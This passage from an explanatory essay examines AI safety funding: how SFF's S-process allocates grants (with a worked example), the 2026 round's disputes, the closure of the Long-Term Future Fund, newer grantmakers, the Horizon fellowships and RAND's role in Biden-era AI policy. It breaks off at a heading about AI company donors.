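| 1 | Ann | Theory group | 10 beats 7 for the course |
| 2 | Bo | Newsletter | 9 beats 7 for the course |
| 3 | Ann | Theory group | 9 beats 7 for the course |
| 4 | Bo | Training course | 7 beats 5 for more newsletter |
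| 5 | Ann | Theory group | 8 beats 7 for more of the course |
| 6 | Bo | Training course | 7 beats 5 for more newsletter |

The theory group ends up with $150,000, the course with $100,000 and the newsletter with $50,000.

Other ways of combining the same opinions would give very different results. If the software averaged the two sets of values, the theory group's first step would score 5 and the newsletter's 4.5. The course would never score below 6, so it would get all $300,000, although it is nobody's favourite. The course would also get everything if each evaluator could veto projects they considered worthless. If Ann decided alone, the newsletter would get nothing.

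The funder's trust in each evaluator also affects the grants. If the funder prefers Bo's judgement and gives him four of the six turns, the theory group drops to $100,000 and the course rises to $150,000. The newsletter still gets $50,000, because Bo thinks its second step is worth less than the course.

The curves also show where more money would go after the budget runs out. With another $50,000, Ann's next turn would go to the course. After its 2025 round, SFF (2025) published further recommendations of this kind to show other donors which projects could use more money than Tallinn had provided.

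### Excitement and averages in practice

SFF says it designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about. An evaluator who objects can't block a grant but can ask SFF to mark it publicly with an asterisk. The 2025 list has two asterisks beside Ovelle Bio, a company for which the process recommended $667,000.

SFF still uses averages, however. SFF (2025) describes a simulated evaluator that averages all the real evaluators' curves and takes part alongside them. In the example, it would put all its money into the course. In 2025 the simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, including $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to the research organisation FAR AI. It directed nothing to MIRI, but three evaluators in a separate track directed $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million.

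Since 2025, applicants have also been able to ask for a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too. The software ranks these applicants higher because it counts the outside money as part of the benefit. About 28% of the money recommended in 2025 was in matching pledges. A matching pledge gives a project a reason to find other supporters, but it is less useful to a project that only one evaluator understands.

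### Errors that the software can't catch

The S-process combines opinions without testing whether they are true. If Ann and Bo both overrate the course because they read the same flattering account of it, the software will still allocate money to it.

Evaluators have little time for each application. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, one of the 2026 evaluators recalls that SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work. This included glancing at 150 to 200 applications in an hour, or about 20 seconds each, and evaluating at least 50, which would allow 36 minutes each if they did nothing else. The evaluator spent much longer than 30 hours but thinks they read no application in full. Most evaluators were new to the work and lacked information that professional grantmakers have, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next.

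The curves can also misrepresent what an evaluator thinks. One evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could do any good with more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed some of them after the critic objected. Someone who thought they might be that evaluator replied that the figure had made more sense in context. Even a small slip can move money between applicants. If Ann let her curve for the theory group fall to zero after $100,000, the software would move $50,000 from the group to the course.

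In response to several of the complaints, SFF's staff said that the number of proposals had risen from about 120 to about 200 in a year, and that evaluators could use the software to divide up the detailed work. They were wary of shortening the long application form because they expected a shorter one to attract more careless applications. They didn't dispute the 30 hours, and another evaluator from the same round endorsed the whole critique. Even so, the critic thought the grants were probably more than half as valuable as those a better system would make with the same budget.

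Conflicts of interest are a particular danger when a grant needs only one supporter, because the rule that lets an unusual project get funded despite doubters also lets an evaluator do a friend a favour. In the example, Ann could send $150,000 to a theory group that employed her partner, even though Bo considers it worthless. SFF could require evaluators to declare such ties and leave those applicants to others, but it would still depend on their honesty.

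### The 2026 round

Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026. SFF took applications for the main round until 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September. According to Manifund, the recommendations totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants by mid-October, after downward revisions. SFF had estimated a total of $14 million to $28 million.

The round had three groups of evaluators. In 2024, SFF added separate tracks for evaluators who focus on values it calls freedom and fairness (SFF, *S-Process Tracks*, 2026).

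| Evaluators | 2025 estimate | 2025 result | 2026 estimate | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6m–12m | $14.97m | $10m–20m | $13.49m |
| Fairness Track | $2m–4m | $1.80m | $2m–4m | $8.02m |
| Freedom Track | $2m–4m | $13.99m | $2m–4m | $31.22m |
| Simulated average | none | $3.58m | none | $10.40m |
| Total | $10m–20m | $34.33m | $14m–28m | $63.13m |

Moskovitz's arrival explains only part of the gap, because Tallinn's own share, $34.10 million, was already above the top of the estimate. SFF also had a warning the year before, when the Freedom Track recommended more than three times the maximum of its estimated range. SFF kept the same range for 2026, and the track then recommended almost eight times that maximum. Low estimates may discourage a group that needs $2 million from writing a long application.

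Evaluators don't always keep to their own track, so the result doesn't mean that half the money went to projects about freedom. In 2025, the Freedom Track's evaluators recommended more money than the entire process gave to applications that had asked to be considered under that track. SFF acknowledged that evaluators had crossed between tracks so often that the tracks meant less. The 2026 figure probably shows how much the funders trusted a few people. The three Freedom Track evaluators directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with about $2.2 million each for the six in the Main Track.

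Applicants who can't wait five months can ask for a Speculation Grant. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. If the main process later recommends more, SFF deducts the earlier payment, and if it recommends less, the applicant keeps the whole Speculation Grant. In 2025, Speculation Grants exceeded the later recommendations by only $0.59 million in total. This is mildly reassuring about the quick decisions, though many were for small amounts that the evaluators could easily match.

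### When the organiser says no

The 2026 round went badly in other ways. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs the process, declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted in September that the round had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

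SFC asked a panel of nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the panel's views aren't binding. Early messages mistakenly told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, and Ashkie takes responsibility for the mistake.

A project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to get through the S-process, and the panel has no veto, but SFC can still refuse to handle the grant. Tallinn or Moskovitz could then pay the applicant directly, since the process doesn't bind the funders, but most applicants have no easy way to ask them.

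There is a good reason for some check of this kind. Suppose 12 evaluators independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A process that gives the most weight to its most enthusiastic member will therefore fund some projects that nearly everyone else can see are dangerous. The problem in 2026 was that SFC was still working out its policy while evaluators were spending time on applications. It could have published the policy before the deadline, and perhaps asked for outside opinions only when several evaluators objected to a grant.

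SFC wants advice from groups that know the area, but such groups may compete with the applicants for money. Only four of the nine organisations on the panel have agreed to be named. Three of these, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, were recommended for grants of between $289,000 and $919,000 in SFF's 2025 round. SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but keeps each organisation's answer private. This lets the advisers speak freely, but an applicant can't tell whether a rival opposed them.

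On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, three days after announcing it. SFF said it had learned of public statements by him that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. Whatever the merits of that decision, other grantees now know that an announced recommendation isn't a promise. The FTX grantees had reason to regret not waiting for their money, and a careful SFF grantee will wait for it before hiring anyone.

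### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund typically gave $10,000 to $150,000 at a time, often to people or projects too small or too new for most other funders. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The average had to pass a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 before rising to 2.9 as money became scarcer.

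Under that rule, a project with scores of 5 and 0 averages 2.5 and misses the higher threshold, while one with two scores of 3 passes. The S-process would probably rank the first project higher. Averaging is safer when a bad grant could do harm, but it puts an applicant at a disadvantage if only one manager understands the idea. The fund had deliberately chosen managers with different principles, which made such disagreements more likely.

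Through 2024 the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025, worth $1.2 million. For 2026 it lists 13 grants worth $0.69 million, but a separate chart of payments shows 18 worth $1.52 million. The fund's last detailed grant report covers the period up to March 2024, so donors had little explanation of these later figures.

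EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. The outgoing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. That is plausible, because checking a small grant costs about as much as checking a large one. If legal and administrative checks cost $2,000 per grant, that is 5% of a $40,000 grant but only 0.02% of a $10 million one. But the fund had managed many such grants every year until 2024, so this friction doesn't explain the sudden drop unless the rules or staffing also changed.

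Of the roughly $3.7 million that remained, about $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and other projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund makes grants of a similar size for technical safety, governance, field-building and forecasting. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time with help from two part-time advisers.

A full-time head should help applicants get answers sooner. However, the fund still belongs to EA Funds and supports individuals, so it may have the same difficulties. It aims to reply within six to eight weeks but warns on its application form that replies may take longer. By 1 November it had published no grants, although it had promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year. BlueDot's grants now meet some of the need for funding among people changing careers.

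### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, uses much the same method as SFF but asks less of applicants and evaluators, and aims to hold rounds monthly instead of yearly. The organisers at first expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and later raised the estimate to about $45 million.

Lightcone Commons charges a fee of 5% on top of each grant, and 2 percentage points of that go to the evaluators. On $45 million in grants, the evaluators would receive $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed by November, before any discounts for large funders. Paying evaluators should make it easier to expect careful work from them, but it also gives them a reason to prefer larger rounds, a milder version of the incentive the FTX Future Fund gave its regrantors.

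Some people also have budgets for immediate grants, which later rounds pay back. Suppose one of them gives $50,000 to a project that can't wait. If the next round allocates $80,000 to the project, the first $50,000 refills the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $30,000. If the round allocates only $20,000, the grantor gets back only that much. This rewards grantors for predicting which grants the evaluators will like, and those may not always be the good ones.

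Lightcone Commons expected to announce its first recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November it had published no results or list of grantees, but the funders had apparently made their decisions: Manifold Markets, a forecasting site, said that day that the funders had agreed to give it $275,000. The second round was due to close in mid-December. At least two evaluators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, had also served in SFF's 2025 round, so an applicant rejected by one may be judged by some of the same people at the other.

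Manifund goes further in letting individuals decide. Applicants post their proposals in public, and regrantors often fund the ones they like within days. In the first ten months of 2026, Manifund funded about 167 projects, at an average of roughly $42,000 each. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund that aims to decide within a week. Unlike the FTX Future Fund, Manifund lets outsiders see who is funding what. But public proposals don't suit sensitive security or policy work.

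A related experiment called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at most 36% of endorsed applicants received grants. A faster procedure can't help the rest without more money.

SFF and Lightcone have also tried paying for work after it is done. SFF offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI companies for security risks such as leaks. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a Lightcone programme for research on AI systems that accept correction, has given $75,000 in prizes for finished work. With a prize, the funder doesn't have to predict who will succeed, but someone still has to pay for the work in the meantime. SFF says it will consider grants to help prepare the inspections.

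### Should funders use scorecards?

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety in Washington. It shut down in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. That year he argued that AI safety funders lacked both formal criteria and experience of how other foundations make grants.

He looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF to see what experience they had outside effective altruism. He found one person who had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job, three who had spent a few years running or delivering programmes at ordinary nonprofits, and two who had briefly held unrelated jobs at charities. He found nobody who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He relied on public biographies and left out staff working on other causes, such as Longview's Carl Robichaud, who had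 spent ten years making nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation. The AI safety staff of at least one funder could therefore consult an experienced grantmaker.

Green-Lowe had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants on the American west coast. Judges used a written scorecard that gave, for example, up to eight points for providing the promised number of apartments and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants could see in advance what would earn money and later see how they had scored.

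By contrast, Open Philanthropy told him by email that it doubted his group's political aptitude and thought its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. Longview said only that it had found better opportunities. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard refusal. An SFF evaluator told him that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If several evaluators defer to the same people, the S-process will count one opinion several times.

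His claim that the funders have no criteria goes too far, because Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks. It gave them no weights, though, and judged applications "holistically", so an applicant couldn't tell how much a weak record mattered. The S-process, by contrast, requires evaluators to put precise numbers on the value of each grant, but not to base those numbers on common reasons. For the 2026 round, SFF gave evaluators an AI tool that compared their notes with a checklist of seven useful features, but they didn't have to follow it.

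One grantmaker warned Green-Lowe that if funders rewarded meetings in Congress, advocates would arrange hundreds of pointless ones. Green-Lowe answered that a scorecard could also measure the quality of the meetings, and that grantmakers could overrule the total score if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund used formal criteria, but Green-Lowe could name several that did.

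Another manager had once suggested estimating how many millionths of the risk of catastrophe each project would remove, but by 2025 thought such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thought a rough estimate would still be better than none. That is true if the estimate is right to within about a factor of ten. But if two grantmakers' figures for the same project differ by a factor of a thousand, adding them to a scorecard would make the ranking look more reliable without improving it.

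The best argument for discretion is that a scorecard needs results that people can observe and agree are good, such as a clean bed in a shelter, and AI safety has no equivalent. Scorecards also suit projects that resemble earlier ones, so someone proposing a new kind of organisation may have no record to score. A process with published rounds and independent judges could also be slow enough to lose applicants who have other job offers to answer.

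This is a stronger argument against scoring a first grant of $50,000 than against scoring the renewal of a $2 million budget. By the time of a renewal, the funder can compare what the group achieved with what the funder expected. Green-Lowe says he might have turned down the work in 2023 if he had known what the donors expected. Even if scorecards didn't improve any decisions, clearer expectations could keep a group from hiring people for a plan its donors won't continue to support.

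More experienced staff and written criteria also wouldn't necessarily lead to more money for advocacy, which is what he wants. If most of a funder's staff are researchers, they may write a scorecard that favors papers. Outsiders could then see that preference and argue against it, but the funder would still be using it to choose grants.

A funder could test his proposal at little cost. Two staff members could judge 50 past applications with a scorecard while two others judged the same applications without one. None of them would know how the projects had turned out. The funder could then compare each pair's forecasts with the actual results. The 50 would have to include applications the funder had rejected, because some of those applicants found money elsewhere.

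## The Horizon fellowships: paying for policy staff in government

Green-Lowe's group lobbied Congress from outside. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped start, pays people who know AI or biotechnology to work inside congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks. In 2023 Politico reported that these placements had given one donor's network unusual access to the people writing AI policy. Republican politicians have since made similar accusations against the Biden administration and its advisers.

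### From application to office

Remco Zwetsloot, who founded Horizon with Joan Gass, had the idea while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2019 he kept meeting people who understood AI well but had never worked in policy. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that hiring them was risky, and that it was easier to hire policy people and teach them some AI.

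Applicants answer written questions, go through interviews and do short paid work tests, according to Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a copy of Horizon's advertisement. Successful applicants get about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to offices that might host them. If a fellow and an office choose each other, they decide together what the fellow will do, and Horizon pays the fellow to work there full-time for one or two years. One early fellow helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID tests and masks.

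Fellows earn $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. In 2023 the salaries were $105,000 and $70,000. Zwetsloot keeps salaries far below what technology companies pay because he wants people who would stay in government on a government salary.

The call for the 2027 cohort, which closed on 30 August 2026, offered a network of more than 100 fellows and alumni (Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026)). Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* gives a cohort size of 27 and mentions plans for state-level fellowships in Texas. Horizon also runs workshops and a part-time course for people moving into AI policy. In its review of 2025, Horizon said that all its programmes together had helped more than 150 people into technology policy over three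 years (Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service — Fellows Placed*).

More than 90% of former fellows reportedly went on to full-time jobs in policy or government. Founders Pledge's charity recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, says that everyone who finished stayed in policy or public service. Either figure is impressive, but Horizon, like MATS, picks people who already want such careers, and some would have found policy jobs without it.

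### Who pays, and how older fellowships differ

Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became an independent nonprofit, and the sources of its money are harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which uses tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%, in a single grant. Another 59% came through organisations that manage donor-advised funds, such as National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Donors to these funds recommend where the money goes, but the filings name only the organisation. Some of that money may have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, so their share could be well above 39%.

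Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies. fundsforNGOs reports that Horizon also takes no money from governments or companies. But someone who got rich at an AI company could still give through a donor-advised fund, and outsiders wouldn't know.

Congress hosted privately funded experts before Horizon existed. Scientific and engineering societies have paid for scientists to work there since the 1970s, through fellowships run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress sent its 16th cohort to the House and Senate in 2026. Its *Where They're Serving* describes 15 technologists who advise on data privacy and energy as well as AI. Horizon covers fewer subjects and places its fellows with a wider range of hosts.

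For the charge of undue influence, the most important difference between Horizon and the older programmes is how the funding is divided. When many societies each pay for a fellow or two, no single society can do much to change the fellows' outlook as a group. Horizon got its start from one foundation with strong views about AI. It has since donated to the older programmes itself, giving $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*.

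### What Politico reported

Politico published an article on Horizon in October 2023, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy's money paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in Washington. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help write AI legislation, and each of them had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees involved in AI rules.

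Those placements are documented, whereas Politico inferred that the fellows belonged to a network that was pushing Washington towards long-term risks. It also reported critics' fear that this would distract Congress from regulating the harms AI was already causing. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which seems too strong, because Horizon had a public web page about its fellows by June 2024 and Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants.

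Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had let him run the project independently from the start, and that Horizon takes no policy positions and doesn't teach any to fellows. He added that some of the sharper critics of AI companies are former employees of those companies. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine.

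In December Politico wrote about the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that had helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million in April 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts as he chose. He spent part of the money on training people for technology policy and part on research for policymakers.

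Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section of Biden's executive order that required AI developers to report to the government on their most powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND defended itself more generally by saying that it exists to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An unnamed AI researcher thought RAND had gone beyond technical help and become an "influence operation", because it had proposed key provisions instead of helping officials write down their own ideas (Liberty Nation).

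Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND after the criticism. It lists three more gifts, of $2.5 million, $5 million and $6 million. It added $2.5 million in May 2025, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). That September it gave $10 million over three years for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities (Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*). The seven gifts add up to $42 million.

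### Did private money choose the people?

Critics used these reports to allege undue influence. They claimed that private donors chose the people, that those people shaped policy, and that the policy served the donors or favoured certain companies.

Horizon decides who gets into the programme, and host offices choose from the people it selects. The office's choice doesn't cancel the effect of Horizon's. Suppose half of all qualified technologists think catastrophic risk should be the government's first concern about AI, but 80% of the people Horizon selects do. An office that picks one of them without asking about this has an 80% chance of getting someone with that view, even though it was free to choose.

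The 80% figure is invented, and outsiders have little evidence of what Horizon's fellows believe. Its recruitment suggests some tilt toward people worried about AI. An effective altruism job board, many of whose readers already have that worry, listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. But the careers services of ordinary universities, including Binghamton and Rutgers, advertise it too. Zwetsloot mentions fellows who worked on testing AI tools for fairness and on technology infrastructure in Africa, neither of which is an obvious priority for someone worried about extinction.

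The leaders of these organisations also overlap. Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which Zwetsloot helped to launch. Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder. By 2024 Matheny was on Horizon's board while running RAND, one of the think tanks that host fellows. Open Philanthropy probably didn't need to choose individual fellows to get people it liked, because it had funded the people who chose them.

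### Did the people shape policy?

Most of the evidence about Horizon concerns access. Lazzaro names the offices where fellows worked but doesn't identify any provision that a fellow wrote. Congressional staff often draft legislation and decide which experts a senator hears from, so a fellow could have a real effect on policy. But a senator might have asked for a fellow partly because they already wanted to regulate AI.

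RAND's influence is much better documented. In a letter to Matheny on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024), Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that a senior RAND official had made six recommendations to Congress less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and that all six were in it. Officials were already working on the order by then, so the match doesn't show who had the ideas first, and RAND's testimony may partly reflect what the White House was planning. RAND's written drafts are stronger evidence of its influence, though the White House still chose what to use.

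A third case is Ben Buchanan, who led a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money at the time, $97 million from 2019 to 2021. Matheny, then a White House adviser, brought Buchanan into the administration in 2021. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on advanced chip exports to China.

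The arrangement used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the federal government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked in the White House, but the government reimbursed it every month. Unlike a Horizon fellow, he was therefore paid by taxpayers. Donors had funded the think tank where he worked beforehand, which probably helped him get the post. He says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

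### Whom did the policy serve?

The policies suited the donors' beliefs. Open Philanthropy wanted governments to know about dangerous AI models before companies released them, and the order's reporting rules were a step toward that. The grants presumably had such an aim, since Open Philanthropy made them under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

The accusation that the donors profited is more serious. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. In September 2023, Anthropic announced the trust that helps oversee it, with Matheny as one of the five trustees. So the chief executive of the think tank helping with the order also had an official role at a company the order would regulate. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, more than a year after the order.

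The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system would protect large companies from competition, because few others could meet its requirements. A $2 million safety review that is a small expense for a company spending billions might ruin a start-up. This is a good argument against Blumenthal's licences, but Congress never adopted them.

That argument is weaker against Biden's order, which required reports but not a licence. For most kinds of model, the reporting rule initially applied only to training that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which small start-ups couldn't afford. The cost of reporting therefore fell on companies like OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and not on their smallest competitors.

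The chip controls are a harder case. They hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. But they benefit every other American AI developer in the same way, and they reduce American chip companies' sales. Anthropic was also only months old when Buchanan joined the White House. Even the Examiner accepts that ties to a think tank don't prove that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

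Cruz's letter claimed much more than this evidence supports. It called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is wrong, because most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. Both the general charge and his version of it omit a simpler complaint, which is that a rich couple's money put more trained staff in Washington who shared their view of which AI risks matter most, while people with other worries had no comparable donor. That complaint doesn't require anyone to have profited. Zwetsloot's rules on donors don't address it, because Horizon can reject every attempt to buy a policy and still change who works on policy in government.

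Other donors have done the same with fewer intermediaries. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid a senior official in the White House science office. Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies at the time. If offices had to publish who pays each fellow, and how much of that funder's money comes from each large donor, voters could judge such cases. Horizon might resist naming its donors, but it asks the public to trust its independence, and disclosure would let people check it.

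### The cost of a backlash

Cruz sent his letter in September 2024 and gave RAND two weeks to answer. He wanted a detailed account of its part in the order and the names of everyone who had worked on it, anyone RAND had hired from the federal government since October 2023, and anyone who had also been paid by another organisation. Cruz was then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so refusing carried less risk for RAND than defying a subpoena would have. Republicans won the Senate two months later, and Cruz became the committee's chairman.

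Much of the letter was about research on online misinformation that RAND had done for the government, which Cruz described as helping to censor conservatives. He presented AI safety as the next stage of the same project. A grant for AI policy can therefore draw a grantee's unrelated work into a political fight. In separate letters to federal agencies, Cruz complained that staff borrowed under the 1970 law might serve their organisations' funders instead of the public.

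The Examiner's article appeared in April 2026, nearly five years after Buchanan joined the White House, and relied on records the paper obtained under freedom of information law. Funders who judge a placement when it ends will miss harm that appears this late. A legal and fairly ordinary arrangement can also look suspicious years later, when the donor's old investment has become valuable.

If one funder supports many groups, a scandal at one of them can hurt the others. Imagine a placement grant that does 10 units of good but has a 5% chance of causing a scandal. If a scandal does 40 units of harm to the grantee alone, the expected cost is 2 units and the grant is worthwhile. If it also does 20 units of harm to each of ten other groups with the same funder, the expected cost rises to 12 units:

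0.05 × (40 + 10 × 20) = 12

The grant now does more harm than good. A small donor with one grantee could make it with much less risk to everyone else, which is another reason to want more donors in the field. Good Ventures' 2025 decision to consider more right-of-centre policy groups may also help, because a network with allies in both parties is harder to attack as partisan.

Industry had its own reasons to fight regulation, so this backlash isn't the only cause of safety advocates' losses in Washington. Five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, before Politico had written about Horizon. *The Influence Machine*, a 2026 newsletter essay, estimates that technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million in 2025, against about $5.5 million in disclosed spending by political committees on the safety side. These two figures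 aren't comparable, because the first covers lobbying on every subject and the second covers only one kind of political spending. But the gap is so large that a better comparison would probably still show industry spending more.

The same essay quotes IBM's chief lobbyist as saying that IBM had outmanoeuvred the AI safety lobby, and that the safety lobby had fewer ties in Washington and knew less about how the city worked. He was praising his own team, but his account is hard to reconcile with Politico's description of a powerful network. Perhaps the network was influential in a few offices where people cared about AI early, but weak almost everywhere else.

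Industry figures now have more direct access to the president than any fellow does. In spring 2026 President Trump appointed a science advisory council co-chaired by Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his adviser on AI. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) found one scientist among the 13 appointees. That May, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped persuade Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Neither event seems to have been a reaction to policy grants, but they suggest that a funder that places staff below the decision-makers can lose out to anyone who can reach the president directly.

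### Too much research and too little advocacy?

Green-Lowe thinks safety funders have been too timid in politics. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that it should be the other way round. In his view, researchers have already produced a dozen or so good proposals, but hardly anyone turns them into text that Congress could vote on or campaigns to get them passed, so another advocate could do more good than another researcher.

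He blamed the funders' staff, among whom he counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. People with research backgrounds may find a paper easier to judge than a lobbying campaign, and they may know the paper's author. His Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025, so he has a personal interest in the question. But the pattern he describes also appears in an earlier account, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). Open Philanthropy's money reached IAPS, which published research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wanted to become a major political player, relied on its co-founder's own money. The AI Policy Institute, which was planning to lobby, relied on anonymous donors from technology and finance.

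There were exceptions. The Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy funded, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. 80,000 Hours lists the campaign that stopped a proposed ban on state AI laws as one of the successes that depended on philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for refusing Green-Lowe were about his group's political skill and record, and didn't amount to a rejection of advocacy. A funder may be willing to support advocates and still find few who meet its standard, especially if its staff can't easily recognise a good one. Coefficient now has an office in downtown Washington and grantmakers who specialise in American policy, which should help it recognise good advocates.

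American tax law is another reason for funders to be cautious. A private foundation can freely pay for research and fellowships, but it faces heavy taxes if it pays directly for lobbying. Donors can avoid these taxes by funding a separate organisation that is allowed to lobby, but they lose their tax deduction. Moskovitz had also said that each contested grant used up some of his political influence. Grantmakers have also regretted funding advocacy that provoked a backlash.

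That last reason is weaker than it looks, because Horizon and RAND worked quietly and faced a backlash anyway. The Politico stories were damaging partly because few people outside Washington had heard of the arrangements. A registered lobbyist says openly who employs them and what they want, so opponents may attack them for it but can't claim to have uncovered anything.

Green-Lowe's ratio also depends on how one classifies people. A Horizon fellow in a senator's office is neither a researcher nor an advocate in his sense, yet may do the drafting he says is missing. RAND counts as a research organisation, but its staff gave the White House usable text when officials there wanted it. This supports his view that somebody has to turn ideas into usable language, but it also shows that an advocate isn't always the right person to do it, because officials asked RAND for help partly because of its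 research.

The executive order lasted less than 15 months, until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn it and suggested that Congress consider permanent legislation. RAND's work had needed only a willing White House, but a law would have needed votes from legislators who had never asked for RAND's advice and whose constituents had barely heard of the subject. Advocates try to win those votes, and Green-Lowe is probably right that funders had paid for too few advocates to do that part of the job.

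## Anthropic's donors and the OpenAI Foundation: safety money from AI companies

Most of the donors described so far made their fortunes at older technology companies or in cryptocurrency. The largest new fortunes belong to people at the companies that AI safety groups study, advise and sometimes try to stop. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after its founders and many of its employees promised much of their stock to charity. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about a quarter of the company.

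### What the promises are worth

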